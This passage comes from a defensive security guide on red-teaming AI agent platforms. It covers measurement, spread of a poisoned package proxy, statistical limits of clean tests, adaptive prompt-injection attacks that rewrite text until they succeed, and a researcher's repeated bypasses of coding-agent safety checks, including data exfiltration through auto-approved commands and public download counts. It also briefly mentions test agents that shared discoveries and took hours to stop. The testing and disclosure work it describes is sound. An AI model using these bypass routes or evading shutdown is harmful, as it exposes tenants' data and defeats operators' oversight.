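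The team can partly check the first production-only invariant by reading permission lists. To test revocation, it should use test accounts at the outside services and get those companies' consent first, because repeated attempts to use a revoked token look like an attack.

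## How should the results be measured and acted on?

Security tests of AI agents usually produce an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets an agent to do something its user did not want. The rate helps to compare models but is a poor guide to a platform's safety.

Suppose hostile web pages fool the agents on one platform 5% of the time, but each agent's credentials open only one file. On a second platform the pages fool agents 1% of the time, but any fooled agent can reach the key that signs tokens for every tenant. The second platform is much more dangerous, because the attacker needs to fool only one agent. If each of its 200 agents reads one hostile page, and their chances of being fooled are independent, the attacker has an 87% chance of fooling at least one.

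The rate also depends on how users word their requests. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks worked much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever the content called for. A buyer who asks an agent to deal with a supplier's email therefore takes a bigger risk than one who asks for the price of oak, even with the same model on the same platform.

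Most benchmarks also don't measure how much damage an attack does. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed five benchmarks and found that four mainly use a fixed yes-or-no check. Such a check can give the same result whether the agent leaked one price or every tenant's contracts.

### What to measure instead

A red team on the example platform could record six things for every attack.

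| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Agents and tenants reached | Count the agents that received the testers' marker, and separately those that acted on it |
| Highest authority gained | Use a scale: one agent's task, one tenant's data, another tenant's data, control of a shared component, power to issue credentials for everyone |
| Time to detection | From the testers' first forbidden action to the first alarm |
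| Time from detection to decision | From the alarm to the order to respond |
| Time to full revocation | From the order until the last service refuses the last stolen credential |
| Reach of the shutdown | Agents still running after the order, by a count on the host machines |

The worst run matters more than the average. If nine attacks reach one agent each and the tenth reaches all 200, the average is about 21 agents, which is far from the result of any single attack.

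The team should record each response time separately because each calls for a different fix. A faster alarm, for example, could not have shortened the five and a half hours that OpenAI's responders took to begin stopping the tests on 19 July 2026. If nobody notices an attack, the team should record it as undetected for the whole test. Leaving out undetected attacks would make the average detection time look better as detection got worse.

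After a shutdown order, the count of stopped agents should come from the host machines because the orchestrator's own list may be incomplete. If the order stops 196 of 200 agents, the success rate is 98%, but the four still running may be the ones the attacker controls.

### How fast a poisoned component reaches agents

Suppose an attacker poisons the package proxy, and each of the 200 agents fetches something from it at random moments, on average once every five minutes. The chance that a given agent has fetched nothing after t minutes is e^(−t/5), so the expected number of exposed agents is:

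200(1 − e^(−t/5))

| Minutes after the poisoning | Agents exposed, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36 |
| 2 | 66 |
| 5 | 126 |
| 10 | 173 |
| 30 | More than 199 |
| 60 | Practically all 200 |

If an alarm sounds after one minute and a person takes ten more to decide, about 178 agents are exposed before anyone acts. An alarm twice as fast would reduce that by only two. If the alarm automatically cut off the proxy, 36 agents would be exposed. To limit exposure to 20 agents, the platform would have to detect the problem and stop the fetching within about 32 seconds.

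Under OpenAI's new timetable, a pause can come about an hour after the worrying activity. That is fast enough for an attack that develops over hours, but on the example platform a poisoned package would reach almost every agent within that hour.

So software has to take the first step, and a person can decide afterwards whether to reverse it. That step should cause little disruption, such as stopping the proxy from supplying new packages while agents continue with those they have. Operators may already be adopting this approach. SC Media cites a Reuters report that OpenAI told lawmakers it was developing automated shutdown.

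An automatic response needs an alarm that is rarely wrong, and detectors of hostile text are not yet accurate enough. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of web pages that differed only in whether they contained a prompt injection. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model when it judged every page, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the harmless ones. If each of the 200 agents read a page every five minutes, that rate would produce more than 330 false alarms an hour. A small detector that the researchers trained wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML, which would produce about 32 an hour. Ordinary pages might cause fewer false alarms, because every harmless page in the test matched an attack page in everything but the injection.

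Safer triggers for the response would be events that ordinary work never produces, such as the use of a fake key planted in the store of contracts or a request from a sandbox for an administrator's token. An attacker who learns what triggers the response could still set it off to stop work, which is another reason to choose a mild first step.

The operator can also slow the spread of a bad package by sending each new package only to the dummy tenants' agents for its first hour. During that hour, a bad package can damage at most a few agents while staff watch for trouble. This does not help when the attacker controls the proxy, because the proxy decides which agents receive each package.

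The formula assumes that agents fetch independently and at random times. If the orchestrator starts all the day's work at nine o'clock, most agents could be exposed within a minute, so testers should use the real intervals from the proxy's log. Stopping the proxy does nothing for agents that have already fetched the package, so the operator has to check or replace each of them, even if most turn out to be unharmed.

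### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers try 100 times to escape from a sandbox and never succeed. The true rate p could still be above zero, and the largest value that fits the result at 95% confidence comes from:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

If 100 attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the attack's true success rate is about 3%. At any higher rate, 100 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Three divided by the number of trials approximates this limit, so 300 trials without a successful attack give a limit of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%.

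A 3% limit gives little assurance for a platform with 200 agents. If each agent made one attempt with a 3% chance of success, at least one escape would be almost certain. Even at 0.1%, the chance of at least one escape would be about 18%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but runs of the same model with the same instructions may not be. By the formula used earlier for correlated errors, a correlation of only 0.1 would make 100 trials equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the limit would rise from 3% to roughly 28%.

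Tests on isolated agents would miss problems that arise when agents share discoveries, as OpenAI's did on their message board. Where agents might communicate, each trial should be a whole run of the platform with many agents. The team will be able to run far fewer of these trials, and should report the wider limit that results.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

The 3% limit applies only to the attacks the testers used. Static attacks are the same for every target, while an adaptive attacker sees how a particular system responds and revises the attack until it works. All five benchmarks covered by *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* used ready-made attack templates.

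Chen and colleagues measured how much revising an attack raises its success rate, using hostile text found mostly on real websites. Their program puts the text on a page, runs an agent in a sandbox and checks whether the attacker's goal was met. If the attack fails, one model diagnoses the failure, another rewrites the text, and the program resets the sandbox and tries again. The original attacks succeeded on only a few percent of tasks, while the revised attacks succeeded 78.79% of the time on average across the target agents and 95.41% of the time against the most vulnerable one.

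That comparison probably makes the adaptive attacks look somewhat more effective than they are, because they get more tries. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries, even if its wording never changes. The program can also examine how the agent behaved after a failure, which few outsiders could do.

Ma and colleagues gave their attacker less information, only how often each attack worked. A model used those scores to guess the type of defence and write a new attack. They tested ten defences with five models. PIGuard, a filter that looks for hostile text, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that nearly stopped the fixed attacks on that model, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, did about as well against the adaptive ones.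 GPT-4o-mini is old, but the pattern supports the earlier preference for controls that still work after an agent has been fooled.

Other results are harder to generalise. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat, but it used a small model and 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. According to Ma and colleagues' summary, the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) brought success rates against many published defences back above 90%. Those attackers had full knowledge of the defence, and people often helped write the attacks.

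A failed adaptive attack also may not show that a defence is robust. In *RAISED* (2026), developers tested their defence with an attack program that learns from its successes, but for most combinations of model and defence it had none to learn from. The paper concludes that a failed run of this kind "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and claims only that the defence resists fixed attacks.

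A red team should report how many tries it allowed and what the attacker could see. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses a suitable measure called Success@N, the share of cases in which at least one of N tries succeeds. Giving a fixed attack the same N tries as an adaptive one would show how much of the adaptive attack's improvement comes from adapting.

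### Three vendors and the same mistake

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, found a similar pattern in repairs. In 2026 he attacked the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, running with default settings in the companies' own code repositories. These agents work without a person checking each step. They read bug reports and proposed changes, which strangers can submit, and they run in environments that hold valuable credentials.

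In each case, one part of the software classified something as safe, and a later part relied on that classification while acting with more authority. The table draws on *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) and Google's advisory.

| Vendor | Assumption that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A command or address that passed a check would be harmless wherever its output went | A patch after each finding, and later new security features |
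| Google | An unattended agent could trust the folder it was working in | Somebody must now mark the folder as trusted, and the agent enforces the operator's list of permitted tools |
| OpenAI | A more privileged stage could trust instructions left in a shared folder by an earlier one | Separate, isolated jobs for the two stages |

Anthropic's case took three rounds. Its software ran 23 checks on commands, but the checks treated one option as plain text, and another program then ran it. After Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command line, Meged got secrets out through commands that the software approved automatically because they only read data. After another patch, he sent data out through the public download counts on Hugging Face, a site the agent could visit without asking.

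In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says each patch would "redraw the line around what counted as safe", which showed him where to look next. He thinks paying a bounty for each bypass encourages a vendor to consider the matter closed while the underlying weakness remains.

The vendors have a good defense. Meged himself says that Anthropic's fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy, that each one closed the vulnerability it addressed, and that the attacks became harder to detect each time. Anthropic paid him in every round. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the public record of the last flaw, says an attacker first had to get untrusted text to the agent. It also includes a CISA entry listing no known exploitation, but CISA made that entry about half an hour after publication, so it can't rule out later attacks.

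Google changed the design instead, but its fix shows why vendors hesitate to do this. Its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), warns that the change may break existing workflows, some of them silently, and tells users to review each one. Users can also restore trust in a folder with a single setting. The advisory asks those who handle untrusted input to harden their workflow first, but a user in a hurry could skip this step.

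The advisories confirm the main faults at Anthropic and Google. For OpenAI, the evidence is press coverage of findings by Meged, who works for a company that builds automated penetration-testing agents. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that OpenAI also documented the instruction file as untrusted input, and that companies with similar workflows may still be exposed. None of this coverage gives a success rate, so the findings show that the attacks were possible but not how reliably they worked.

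Severity scores are also a weak basis for deciding what to fix first. On the standard scale of 0 to 10, MITRE's record gives the Anthropic flaw 6.0, or medium. Intruder, which tracks published vulnerabilities, lists a second score of 9.1, or critical. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives a draft score of 5.3. The scorers used two versions of the scale and disagreed about whether the attack was difficult, needed a user's involvement, or let the attacker change data as well as read it. An operator would do better to rank faults by the agents, tenants and authority that testers reached on its own platform.

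### Repairing the design

Meged's remedy is to check trust again when a component uses something that another component has already approved. Suppose the testers find that the message bus accepts text from a supplier's page as data, the text gets into a saved memory, and the next agent loads that memory as instructions. Filtering out the testers' wording would stop only attacks that use it. If software checked the source again when the agent loaded the memory, and refused to treat outside text as instructions, the attack would fail however it was worded.

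A patch is worth making on the first day because a redesign may take weeks. The operator should then record which assumption failed and look for other places that rely on it. If testers break the same invariant again after a patch, the operator should treat the repeated failure as a design fault. Under that rule, Anthropic would have started a redesign after Meged's second finding. Counting how often invariants break again would also show whether repairs are improving.

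Every finding should become a permanent, automated regression test. The test needs the original attack, a few variations, and a legitimate task that must still succeed, because a defence can look good by blocking useful work. Ma and colleagues found that most existing defences either did this to a considerable degree or were insecure. The legitimate task would also reveal a workflow that had silently stopped after an update like Google's. But regression tests are fixed attacks, so passing them shows only that known faults haven't returned, and the operator still needs testers who adapt their attacks.

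SC Media recommends repeating the relevant tests whenever models, tools, integrations or permissions change materially. Underhill adds dependencies and default settings to that list. People will miss some of these changes, so the platform could save a fingerprint of its settings and software versions with every test result. When the fingerprint changed, the old result would expire, and the affected tests would run again before the change reached real tenants.

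Even a component that looks unchanged may need retesting. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company AIR found in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Users could pin a plugin to a reviewed version, but none of the four agents checked that it had loaded that version. An attacker could therefore replace the code while the pin still looked correct. A suitable regression test compares the code that runs with the approved code.

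### Disclosing flaws in other people's software

When testers find a flaw in a third-party component, they should report it privately to the component's maker. The report should include the affected versions, the assumption that failed and a demonstration that uses no tenant's data. The testers and the maker should agree on a publication date, often about 90 days later. If several products share the flaw, the testers should tell all the makers at about the same time, because one company's patch can show attackers what to look for in the other products.

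Vendors may respond very differently to reported flaws. AIR found the plugin flaw in May 2026 and reported it to all four vendors in June. By 18 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes, Microsoft had not, and Google had chosen to retire Gemini CLI without fixing the flaw. Yet Google had patched a different problem in the Gemini CLI repository within four days, according to The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks*.

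The operator therefore can't assume that a fix will arrive before the details become public. Until one does, it can remove the component, turn off the affected function, or cut the component's access to credentials and other tenants. For the plugin flaw in Copilot, taking plugins only from hosts that forbid misleading version names would block the known route, though AIR considers an update the only complete fix. The regression test should stay in the daily set and keep failing until the maker repairs the flaw or the operator replaces the component, so nobody mistakes a temporary measure for a repair.
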